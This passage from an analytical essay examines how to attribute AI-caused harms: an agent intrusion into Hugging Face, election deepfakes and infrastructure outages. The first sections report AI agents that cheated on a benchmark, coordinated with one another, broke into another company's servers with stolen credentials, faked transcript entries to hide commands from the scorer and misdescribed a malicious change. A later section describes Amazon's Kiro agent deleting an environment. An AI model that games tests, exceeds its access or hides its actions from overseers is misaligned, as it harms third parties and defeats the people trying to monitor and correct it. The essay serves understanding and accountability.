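No person instructed the attack, but the agents gave one another assignments on a message board they had improvised, and METR notes that some agents may have taken these as instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on a real company's system. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. An investigator who saw only that exchange might reasonably conclude that the second agent was a human operator.

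### What the agents were after

OpenAI's test used a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used to retrieve the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

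Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything. But they had also read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

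In its later timeline, which Schneier quotes, Hugging Face described the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat by taking the test solutions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the benchmark or a similar one. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR reached a somewhat different conclusion, that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. It examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents (the categories overlap). Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main goal for about 60 per cent, and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

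Both accounts describe cheating, but they imply different future targets. Agents that want answers are likely to attack organisations that hold them, while agents that want information about a scorer might attack any system that could conceivably be connected with it. Some agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might host part of the scorer, or the programs they were supposed to be attacking. METR could not determine why they thought so.

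### How good is the evidence about motive?

METR's team had better access than outside investigators usually get. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, where they had all the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts. They traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

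OpenAI nonetheless set the scope of the investigation, supplied the data and could redact non-public information. It excluded some of the most important questions about motive, including how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analysing agents tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository and had described the change as innocent. The analysing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

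Some of the records were also false. To hide their cheating from the scorer, the agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found faked entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All of these entries looked like small tests, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

It seems safe to conclude that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. The victim, the developer and the outside team all say so, and the choice of datasets is consistent with that explanation. The 60–30 split is much less certain, because it comes from AI classifications that METR did not have time to check in detail.

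### Why motive is a poor guide

Investigators often start by asking who stood to gain, because an espionage service looking for secrets tends to choose different targets from a criminal looking for money. The gain in this case was a passing mark in a private test that Hugging Face did not know was taking place, so a list of the company's rivals and enemies would not have included the culprit.

The agents attacked another company to get around a check on how they had obtained their flags, but OpenAI says that its version of the scorer never made that check, so the flags they already had would have been enough.

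Even a complete record of an agent's reasoning may not explain why it acted. Many of the agents had no clear account of how the attack would help them. One that became a leading coordinator wrote that old logs might contain something new, and that it had plenty of budget left to help others. That gives some reason for acting, but it doesn't explain why an agent with time to spare would break into a company's servers instead of stopping. The text an agent writes before it acts may also leave out whatever in its training made the action likely.

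Experiments can help identify the cause. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. When OpenAI added the standard instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the stripped-down test set-up mattered a great deal, whatever reasons the agents gave for their actions. The figure is OpenAI's own, however. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, a sensible precaution that also prevented METR and other outsiders from running a similar test on it.

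OpenAI also reports that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly cheated in elaborate ways, and the training then reinforced the cheating. It says only that this "may have contributed" to the attack, and the published evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### Whose intent?

Criminal law generally looks for a person with a guilty state of mind. In this case, the clearest written evidence of awareness of wrongdoing is in the agents' transcripts, where one agent noted that the user had authorised only the test server and "not HF infra". But a court can't convict software, and none of the published accounts contains evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face.

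Schneier asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that a student, Robert Morris, released in 1988 and that spread across the early internet. The Act's central offences, including causing damage recklessly, require intentional access to a computer without authorisation. When Morris appealed, the court held that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the access, but not that he intended the damage. The comparison is imperfect because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI set its agents to break into only those it had provided for the test.

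Readers of Schneier's post disagreed about whether the Act applied. One thought that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness, which he believed the Act was not meant to cover. Another thought that the Act would certainly apply if Hugging Face displayed a warning against unauthorised access. Such a warning would help to show that the access was unauthorised, but not that a person intended it.

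A prosecutor might look instead at what OpenAI already knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and approved a restart of the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

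If that is right, different people in the company each knew some of the facts. American courts have not agreed on whether prosecutors can combine what several employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge. Even that combined knowledge might not prove intent, because knowing that agents have misbehaved on your own network is different from intending them to enter someone else's. A civil claim for negligence would avoid much of this difficulty, since it would depend on whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

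Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Delangue is probably right that there was no malice, but a company can also cause harm through carelessness.

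Someone who ordered an attack could falsely claim that an agent had acted unprompted, and would often control the only records that could disprove this. OpenAI would have had great difficulty inventing 1,300 very long transcripts that matched another company's logs, but an operator with one agent and one log file could fake the records much more easily.

### How long discovery takes

The table gives delays in three cases. The dates for the Hugging Face case come from the companies' own statements. The dates for the Australian Medicare portal are provisional because no primary statement has confirmed them yet. "Unconfirmed" marks a missing date.

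| Incident (2026) | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim or government | Publication | Delay from first event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July; full reports 26 August | 9 days to discovery and notice, 10 to disclosure, 46 to full reports |
| Three organisations, Anthropic's models | From April, day unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 30 July | 91 to 120 days to disclosure |
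| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unconfirmed | 10 September | Unconfirmed | 84 days to notice |

The Hugging Face count starts on 11 July, when the agents first got into the company's servers. Hugging Face traced related activity back to 9 July, which would add two days. The Anthropic figure is a range because the exact day in April is missing. Incidents at Meta and Google involving the testing firm Irregular belong to the same group, but they can't yet be compared because their dates are also unconfirmed.

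Hugging Face detected its intruder within days and published what it knew, which gave OpenAI something to match. A victim that notices nothing learns of the incident only after the developer finds it and decides to report it. That may partly explain why the other two delays are so much longer, though three cases are too few to establish it.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by revoking credentials and closing the flaws, a week before it knew whose agents were responsible. The later identification mattered more for OpenAI's own systems, where the agents were still active.

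### The cases nobody has traced

These incidents are public because a developer had records, looked at them and disclosed what it found. An incident where any of those steps didn't happen would be missing from the table, so the table doesn't show that unauthorised attacks by agents come to light within a few months.

If victims noticed half of all such intrusions, and developers recognised their own agents in half of those and disclosed half of the ones they recognised, only one incident in eight would become public. These proportions are invented, and the known cases can't show the real ones, because every known case was noticed, recognised and disclosed.

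The same problem makes the delays look shorter than they are, because an intrusion from the spring that a developer will discover next year cannot yet appear in any table. As more of these slow cases emerge, the typical recorded delay may grow even if companies get no worse at finding intrusions.

OpenAI's discovery also depended on some luck. The alert went off because the agents had attacked OpenAI itself. The company had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though it's easier to build an alarm for an event that has already happened. OpenAI had erased the agents' earlier messages on 6 July, when it rebuilt the affected system after the outage, and METR saw only one transcript from before that date.

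Some evidence suggests that similar behaviour is common. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and wanted companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation. METR's count includes only recorded incidents, so it is a minimum.

The least visible cases probably involve agents not run by the large developers. A small company might use an open-weight model and delete its logs every week. If its agent entered a supplier's network without instructions to do so, the supplier would see an automated intruder with no clear aim and probably blame an ordinary criminal. Some unauthorised agent actions may therefore already be recorded as misuse by an unknown person.

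## Can anyone show that AI disrupted an election?

After a break-in, investigators can usually work out what the intruder did. An election gives them less to examine, because ballots are secret and a vote total doesn't record why anybody voted as they did. The statement "AI disrupted the election" also combines four claims that need different evidence:

1. AI made the material.
2. A particular person or group made or spread it.
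3. Voters saw it, and it changed what some of them did.
4. Without it, the result would have been different.

As with the outage at the water utility, proving one claim does little to prove the others. Investigators can identify who made a fake without learning whether it influenced any voters. A campaign of bribes and bought "likes" might also change a result without using AI.

### What would count as evidence

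Software that detects AI-made sound or images looks for statistical traces that generators leave. Compression removes some of those traces, and a new generator may leave different ones. When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more genuine clips than fakes. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine clips, and that 100 of the 10,000 clips in circulation are fake (these figures are invented). It will flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine clips, so about 85 per cent of the clips it flags will be genuine.

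Chatbots may be of little help to voters who want to know whether something is AI-made. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, ran between February and August 2026. Most of the chatbots could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

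Provenance marks are more reliable when they are present. They include hidden watermarks such as SynthID and signed records, attached to a file, that name the camera or program that produced it. Taking a screenshot usually removes the signed record, so its absence is almost no evidence of whether a clip is genuine. A journalist may learn more by asking whether the two people in a recording met that day.

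To find out who made or spread the material, investigators need payment records, phone records, account registrations and AI providers' usage data. Platforms hold much of the data that would link accounts, while outsiders mostly see the posts. Whoever made the material may also have no connection to the people who spread it.

It is harder to show that voters were influenced. Platforms can count views, but bots and repeat viewers inflate the count, and nobody can count the people who hear a recording in a private chat. People also tend to see material that suits the views they already hold. Ideally, researchers would compare similar voters who did and didn't receive a clip, but when it spreads freely, there is no clean comparison group.

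A fake can more easily change the result of a close election, but so can other factors, which makes it harder to call the fake the sole cause. Suppose a candidate loses by 1,000 votes after a fake recording lost her 1,200 votes, a bad debate lost her 3,000 and rain kept 2,000 of her supporters at home. Each passes the but-for test, because she would have won if that one thing hadn't happened. It would be true to say that the fake changed the result, but the same is true of the debate and the rain.

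The table gives the state of the public evidence in three well-known cases.

| Claim | Slovak recording, 2023 | New Hampshire calls, 2024 | Romanian campaign, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI made the material | Very likely | Established | Little evidence |
| Who made or spread it | Maker unknown, some sharers known | Established | Several payers, some disputed |
| Voters were moved | Plausible, unmeasured | Unmeasured | Plausible, unmeasured |
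| The result changed | Doubtful | No | Unknown |

### The Slovak recording

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both denied it was authentic. Šimečka's party then lost to Robert Fico's, which had promised to end military support for Ukraine, and commentators asked whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time.

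CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia* reports that the news agency AFP quickly judged the recording a fake, citing expert analysis and inconsistencies in the voices. The police closed their investigation because they could not trace the person responsible, but a prosecutor ordered them to reopen it. Some of the people who spread the recording are easier to identify. In The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*, Tódová says she realised it was serious when she saw a former judge and a former member of parliament sharing it.

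Much of the case that the recording affected the election rested on Šimečka's apparent lead in exit polls. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) reply in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that Fico's distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. Exit polls are also the wrong comparison, because they record how people have just voted and would already reflect any votes the recording had changed.

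The margin is more informative. Fico's party finished nearly 150,000 votes ahead, and CEDMO estimates that the recording reached over 100,000 people. If it reached 100,000, about three in four would have had to switch from Šimečka's party to Fico's to produce that lead, which is not believable. But the recording also circulated on Telegram and in chain emails, and its full audience is unknown. If a million people heard it, about 7 per cent would have had to switch.

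*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording helped Fico by galvanising disenchanted voters, though it calls its analysis speculative. If so, the recording would have needed to bring out about twice as many people as it would have needed to persuade to change sides, since each new voter closes the gap by half as much. De Nadal and Jančárik put more weight on conditions before the recording, including that only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government and over half believed stories about election manipulation. Those people were receptive to the recording, but many of them were probably going to vote for Fico already.

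The recording probably didn't decide the election, though De Nadal and Jančárik are right to warn against assuming that it did nothing.

### The New Hampshire calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. The US communications regulator's *Forfeiture Order* (FCC, 2024) describes how investigators found the person behind the call.

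An industry group that traces illegal calls found that a number of the calls had entered the phone network through Lingo Telecom. Lingo named its customer, Life Corp., which named an affiliated company, Voice Broadcasting, and its client, the political consultant Steve Kramer. Emails and texts showed that Kramer had sent out the script and set the time of the calls. An acquaintance had made the voice for $150 with software from ElevenLabs, and a separate analysis of the audio had pointed to the same software. Kramer confirmed in an interview that he had written the script.

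Kramer had also planted a false clue. The caller ID showed a number belonging to the family of a former state party chair who was running a campaign for Biden, and Kramer called this "a deliberate move by me". The clue failed because phone companies record who placed a call, whatever number appears on the screen.

This is close to the best attribution one can expect, but it still came too late for the vote. Life's reply to the investigators' subpoena named Kramer and is dated 7 February, 15 days after the primary.

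The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID. That offence requires intent to defraud or cause harm, but not the use of AI or proof that the calls kept anyone from voting. New Hampshire also brought criminal charges, and a jury acquitted him in 2025, so confirming who did what was not enough to decide whether he was criminally liable.

Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, so the calls did not change the result. They may have kept some people at home, and this is one of the few cases where a researcher could check. Voice Broadcasting made 9,581 calls from a list of voters, and American states record who votes (though not for whom). Anyone with the list could compare turnout among the people called with turnout among similar people who were not called.

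### Romania's annulled vote

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had 6.2 per cent in a poll taken just before the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, but won the round with 22.9 per cent. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the authorities published declassified intelligence files, and on 6 December the court annulled the round on its own initiative. According to the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), the court cited the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign, and money from undeclared sources.

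The intelligence files described 25,000 pro-Georgescu TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. According to the University of Portsmouth's *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next*, nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had been largely dormant. The files also described paid influencers and a Telegram channel that coordinated the posts.

Several people appear to have paid for Georgescu's promotion on TikTok, some unintentionally. *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) reports that prosecutors accused the businessman Bogdan Peșchir of helping to fund a network of more than 20,000 fake accounts. They also charged him with bribing 265 voters, mostly through TikTok gifts worth about $879,000. A South African agency, which *Le Monde* traced to a gambling-marketing company, offered influencers €1,000 to post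 a video promoting Georgescu.

*Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win* (Kroet, 2024) reports that a rival party, the centre-right National Liberals, paid for a campaign with about 130 influencers that ended up helping Georgescu. The party's agency had asked for a hashtag meaning "balance and seriousness", but it became "balance and verticality" on the platform that distributed the work, and hundreds of comments promoting Georgescu appeared under the posts. The agency says that someone changed the hashtag without its involvement, and the platform denies having worked for Georgescu. An analyst who saw only the posts would have had little reason to suspect that the Liberals had paid for them.

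The intelligence files suggested that a foreign country had financed the interference, but when Šlerka wrote in May 2025, nobody had proved that Russia was behind it.

The number of fake accounts is also in dispute. *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* (Nuttall, 2026) describes a congressional report that quotes TikTok as saying it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. Yet TikTok had also reported removing a network of 27,217 accounts that promoted Georgescu and another party. Both statements can be true, because an account can promote a candidate without any link to his campaign, and the network TikTok removed, which a seller of fake engagement ran, may not be the one in the intelligence files. Veridica's *FAKE NEWS*, a Romanian fact-check, adds that one private company's position can't replace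 a legal assessment.

All the evidence described so far can be explained without generative AI. Šlerka's newsroom bought 1,000 likes for a cat video in ten minutes, for under three euros. TikTok's recommendation system uses machine learning, and the court may have had that in mind, but the same system handles every candidate's videos. The public evidence shows that somebody manipulated the campaign, but there is little to support the claim that AI played a part.

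In one survey, 73 per cent of Romanians aged 18 to 35 said they had seen content about Georgescu often or very often, which establishes exposure in one age group but not an effect on votes. In the official count, Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, so he would have missed the run-off only if roughly one in six of his voters had deserted him. Fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third. The TikTok campaign could therefore easily have changed who faced Georgescu in the run-off, but it is much less certain that he owed his own place to it.

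### When may a court annul a result?

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, declined to judge the Romanian facts and set out general standards. A court must clearly establish facts that prove irregularities, and the irregularities must be serious enough that they may have influenced the outcome. The court need not prove that they did, because the Commission considers that requirement too strict. National laws differ on how likely an effect must be. Norway and Romania appear to require that it be more likely than not, while in Estonia and Mexico a possible effect is enough.

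Under the Commission's standard, a court that acts on its own initiative must show what evidence it relied on and why it is convinced. It must not rely solely on classified intelligence, because nobody outside could verify the decision. Šlerka reports that the Romanian court never addressed the campaign's influence on the vote and treated unequal competition between the candidates as sufficient. If so, its reasoning falls short of the standard, even if the campaign did change the result.

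The Commission also distinguishes what a campaign says from how it is funded. Free expression protects most political statements, and the Commission doubts that the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulling an election. Secret funding could justify annulment if it was significant enough. A judge who follows this approach would ask who paid for a video and whether they declared the payment, but would not have to decide whether AI made it.

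Some irregularities are easier to measure. If officials count 500 ballots twice, a court can compare that number with the winning margin. It can also limit a new vote to the affected districts, as the Commission recommends where possible. An online campaign usually isn't confined to particular districts, so a court that finds it serious enough may have to annul the whole election.

### Persuasion in experiments and in campaigns

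Experiments give the best evidence that AI can change minds, because researchers decide at random who encounters it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is more impressive because people gave up money rather than just reporting a new opinion.

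Persuading people in an experiment is very different from persuading voters in an election. Participants have generally agreed to take part and pay attention, whereas voters scroll past, hear from the other side and have weeks to forget. Kalla and Broockman (2018) analysed 49 field experiments on American campaigns, and their best estimate of the effect of advertising and personal contact on people's choices in general elections was zero. That work predates chatbots that can argue with each voter individually, so it can't rule out a larger effect from them, but it suggests that a laboratory persuasion score shouldn't be multiplied by the size of the electorate to estimate how many votes AI changed.

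The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 put far more AI material in front of voters than any earlier American election. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 AI-generated ads with total spending of more than $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) reports that the project had called an earlier count "almost certainly" low because AI use is hard to detect.

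Some of these ads have known makers. Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas released an AI-generated video of his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible. Talarico won, but he might have won by more without the video, so the result doesn't show that it failed, just as a Paxton victory wouldn't have shown that it worked.

CNA also reports that US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others tried to sway voters, though their efforts appeared minimal overall. Journalists found no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered counts. OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to place almost 100 invented stories in real news outlets, under the names of seven imaginary reporters. Most of the stories concerned relations between the US and Iran rather than the midterms, so although the case is good evidence of who used AI, it does little to show that AI disrupted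 the election.

A count of posts can be a very misleading measure of influence. UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* (2026), relaying a *New York Times* report, describes a study of six races by the monitoring company Cyabra. About one in nine posts showed signs of inauthentic activity, yet real users accounted for 99.8 per cent of views on X. Cyabra could not determine where the networks came from, and some of the fake profiles had real people behind them.

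AI seems to have been widely used in the midterms but to have changed little. That conclusion could still change, since some operations come to light only much later and fewer people may have been looking for them. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners before the vote.

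### When real material is called fake

In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake the crowd in a photograph from Detroit's airport. The crowd was real, and many other photographs and videos showed it. A secretly recorded conversation rarely has other recordings to confirm it, so a politician who claims a genuine one is fake is harder to refute.

The "liar's dividend" is the support a politician gains by falsely calling a true story misinformation. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend*, with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real political scandal and then read one of several invented replies from the politician. A false claim of misinformation won back more support than silence or an apology. The claim worked against written reports but largely failed against video.

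That last result is less reassuring now, because the surveys predate today's video generators. People who know that anyone can make a convincing video may be more willing to believe a politician who calls a real one fake. The experiments also measured only survey support for politicians, and no one has shown that a false denial has decided an election.

De Nadal and Jančárik point to the reverse trick, in which politicians share a fake and claim to believe it. An official who comments on a doubtful recording therefore risks helping a liar whether they call it real or fake. "We have found no sign of manipulation" is a safer statement than "this is genuine", though a detector score alone is weak support for either.

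### Warning voters, or stopping the vote

Canada's Critical Election Incident Public Protocol doesn't require officials to attribute an incident before announcing it. During a federal campaign, a panel of five senior civil servants may tell the public about an incident, or several incidents together, that threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election. The panel considers how good its information is, but because investigators may be unable to identify the source in time, the protocol makes the effect on the election the deciding factor. A similar panel in Slovakia could have told the public about the recording without knowing who had made it or with what software.

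The threshold is high, and the panel made no such announcement in the 2019 or 2021 elections. It is cautious partly because a warning can itself sway voters. If officials announce that a recording of one candidate is fake, they help that candidate and tell more people about the recording. The officials also work for a government that is usually seeking re-election. A mistaken warning two days before a vote could do more damage than a fake recording, because people have more reason to believe the warning.

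Silence also affects the vote, but a warning that says very little can avoid much of the danger. On 22 January 2024, the day after the New Hampshire calls, the White House said that the recording was fake. Investigators took another 16 days to get Kramer's name, but voters could do without it as long as they knew that the president hadn't recorded the message and that voting in January wouldn't stop them from voting in November. Naming a suspected culprit or beneficiary would have added most of the political risk without helping anyone decide whether to vote.

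Officials need to settle some of this before a campaign starts. The Slovak recording appeared during a legal 48-hour "election silence", which made it harder to rebut, so a country with such a rule might want an exception for corrections. In *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, Horton (2026) reports that Britain's Alan Turing Institute has called for severity thresholds and clear protocols for AI-driven disinformation after crises such as terrorist attacks.

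Halting a vote or ordering a new one needs a much stronger case than issuing a warning, because officials can correct a mistaken warning but can't restore the election that would have taken place. Norway's constitution sets a sensible limit by allowing two-thirds of parliament to order a new election if something extraordinary has prevented a significant portion of the electorate from voting. A cyberattack that wiped the electoral roll on polling day could meet that test, whether a person or an AI system carried it out. A persuasive fake generally would not, because the people it misled could still vote.

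## How can an AI-caused infrastructure failure be told from an ordinary one?

Equipment in power grids, phone networks and water systems logs voltages, commands, alarms and logins, sometimes many times a second, so failures there leave much more detailed records than failures in elections do. But a worn part, a wrong setting, an intruder and an AI system can all leave similar log entries, and the part that fails first is often not the one people notice.

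### How investigators reconstruct an outage

Investigators start by preserving the logs, since many devices overwrite old entries and engineers may erase more when they restart a system. Then they correct for differences between the devices' clocks, because a clock that is two seconds out can make an effect appear to come before its cause. After the blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, investigators had to put thousands of events in order using recorders that did not all keep the same time.

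Once investigators have corrected the times, they can put the events in order and test rival explanations against that order. Suppose engineers at the water utility suspect a power surge. A surge should have disturbed other equipment on the same power supply. If that equipment ran normally, and each pump stopped just after it received a command, a surge is a poor explanation. The engineers can also send the same commands to a spare pump and see whether it stops.

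AI makes replay experiments harder. Conventional control software usually behaves the same way when given the same starting state and inputs. A language model's output is usually partly random, and even with the randomness turned off, it can vary with how the provider's computers process the request. So an agent that behaves well in one replay may still have caused the outage. Replaying the request many times is more informative. If the utility's agent shuts down every station in 12 of 100 replays, the investigators have found a real tendency. If it never does so, they still can't exclude a rate of up to about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

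A replay also needs the same model, which the vendor may have updated or withdrawn since the outage. An update that engineers make to prevent a repeat of the failure can destroy the best chance of explaining it. Besides the command log, investigators need the agent's instructions, the documents it looked up, the replies it got from its tools, and a record of what people approved.

Some uses of AI leave no such records. *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "shadow AI" for systems that staff use without approval or documentation. A technician might paste an error message into a public chatbot and type its answer into a pump controller. The utility's log would show only the technician's command.

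Interactions between automated systems can also cause failures. In October 2025, a large outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began when two copies of a program were updating the same address records. One was running late and applied an old plan. The other then deleted that plan as out of date, which left the address of a major database service blank. The program did not use AI, and investigators would have needed both copies' logs to explain the failure. With two AI agents, they would also have to work out why each responded as it did.

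### AI error or permission error?

On 20 February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing Amazon employees, that AI tools had been involved in at least two AWS outages. The better-documented one happened in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system, and Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment. A service customers use to examine their spending was down for 13 hours in a region of mainland China.

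Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It denied that a second incident had affected AWS.

The two accounts of the December outage mostly agree about what happened but differ over whether the cause was Kiro or its broad permissions. Both pass the but-for test, because Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, and an engineer with the same permissions would probably have tried a less destructive repair. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, but that doesn't show that a person was equally likely to make it.

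The access settings permitted the deletion, but that doesn't tell us whether the engineer wanted it. If the engineer saw the plan and approved it, the outage was largely a human mistake made on an AI system's advice. If the engineer let Kiro decide what to do and Kiro chose badly, the cause was a malfunction. If Kiro ignored a limit that the engineer had set, the deletion was an unauthorised agent action. Outsiders would need the agent's transcript and the approval records to tell which of these happened, and Amazon holds both.

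Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer "user error" as the explanation. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and "AI caused an outage" makes a better headline than "engineer had too much access". Amazon said it had introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. These would be sensible under either explanation.

### When an operator takes bad advice

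An AI system can cause an outage without access to any controls if the person operating them follows its recommendations. Thapa and colleagues ask whether humans, AI or adversaries control outcomes when someone compromises a system. They argue that people can keep the formal authority to decide but lose effective control because they trust the system too readily, can't see how it reached its advice, or have too little time to intervene.

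The main example is an invented but plausible incident on an electricity grid. An operator uses an AI assistant that looks up manuals, incident tickets and notes about the network. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. The operator accepts the recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure and because they are short of time and tired of alarms. The action strains neighbouring systems, and other automated tools reuse the same wrong information.

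The attacker, the assistant and the operator all contributed to the outcome, as did whoever decided that the operator should handle that many alarms at once. But the control-room log would show that a qualified person sent a valid command, and an investigator who looked no further would record human error.

Experiments provide good evidence that people rely too much on automated advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with the help of an automated aid. The students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events that it failed to flag, compared with about 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed the aid's wrong recommendations about two-thirds of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Professional grid operators may do better than students, but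 they also work long shifts and have usually seen the system be right many times.

Investigators should find out how operators approved the AI system's recommendations in practice. If operators accepted 990 of the last 1,000 recommendations, most of them within five seconds, the word "approved" in a log is weak evidence that a person made the decision. Thapa and colleagues offer a framework for asking such questions, but do not measure how often bad advice causes outages. Nobody can measure this well while organisations log commands without the advice that preceded them.

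### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, mostly in under 30 seconds. Juanma Moreno, the president of Andalusia, said that day that the signs pointed to a cyberattack, while António Costa, the president of the European Council, said there were no indications of one. On 29 April, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, reported finding no intrusion into its control systems. Spain's prime minister still declined to rule anything out, and a judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage.

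The Spanish government published its findings on 17 June, 50 days after the blackout. It found no sign of a cyberattack and blamed excessive voltage. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected to prevent damage, which raised the voltage further and caused more disconnections. Too few power stations were available to hold the voltage down, and some that should have helped did too little. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a factual account after 158 days and a final report after 326. The final report also described a combination of technical causes.

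Red Eléctrica's first answer was right, but it covered only the company's own systems. An attacker could have targeted the generators instead, so properly ruling out an attack required records from many companies. That probably explains part of the gap between one day and 50 days.

The companies holding those records also had reason to blame one another. Red Eléctrica said power stations had failed to control the voltage as the rules required, while power companies said Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few stations. The investigators could establish that voltage problems brought down the grid without resolving who was at fault.

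### The US ground stop

On Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. Three days earlier it had announced the national rollout of an AI tool. The tool, called SMART, combines data on weather, flight paths and traffic to help specialists advise the FAA's command centre, according to Carr, in *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?*

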